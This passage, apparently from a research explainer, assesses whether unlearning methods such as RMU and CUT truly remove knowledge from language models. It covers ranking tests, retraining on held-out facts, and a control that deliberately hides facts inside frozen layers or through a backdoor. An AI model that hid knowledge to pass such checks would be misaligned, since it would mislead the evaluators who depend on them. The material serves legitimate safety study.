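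Shone and Dunlap's ranking test has a similar weakness. 凤凰网 reports that the correct answer came first 32% to 47% of the time in models unlearned with K-FADE or CUT, and 72% to 84% of the time after the researchers cancelled part of the disruption inside them. Anyone who relied on the ranking alone would have overestimated how much CUT had removed. The nine models that did not meet the criterion in the main test may therefore still have the knowledge.

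Only Deeb and Roger deliberately hid knowledge to test their method. They trained the first half of a model's layers on invented birth years until the model was 98% accurate. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. Accuracy dropped to 35% on the birth years they wanted to hide and was 82% on the others. After retraining on some of the hidden birth years, the model was 83% accurate on the rest, about the same as on the years it was supposed to keep. The test therefore recovered nearly everything the altered layers could still output.

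This control has limits. Deeb and Roger taught the model facts by fine-tuning and hid them with a method they designed, and they say it is unclear how well the result transfers to more natural cases. They also expect their test to fail if a model hides each fact in a different part of the network, because regaining access to some facts would not help with the others. Planting facts in the pretraining data would give a more realistic control. Researchers could hide those facts with a backdoor or by late suppression, then run every test on both this model and one trained on the same data without the facts.

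For RMU, the evidence that retraining recovers the knowledge outweighs the failure of probes and prompts to find it, at least in the models that Deeb and Roger tested. Two other methods in Jang and colleagues' study, PB&J (PullBack & proJect) and Representation Rerouting, preserved their models' general abilities and withstood every altered prompt. This is encouraging, but withstanding those prompts is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Applying the held-out-facts test to the same models would show whether retraining brings the knowledge back.
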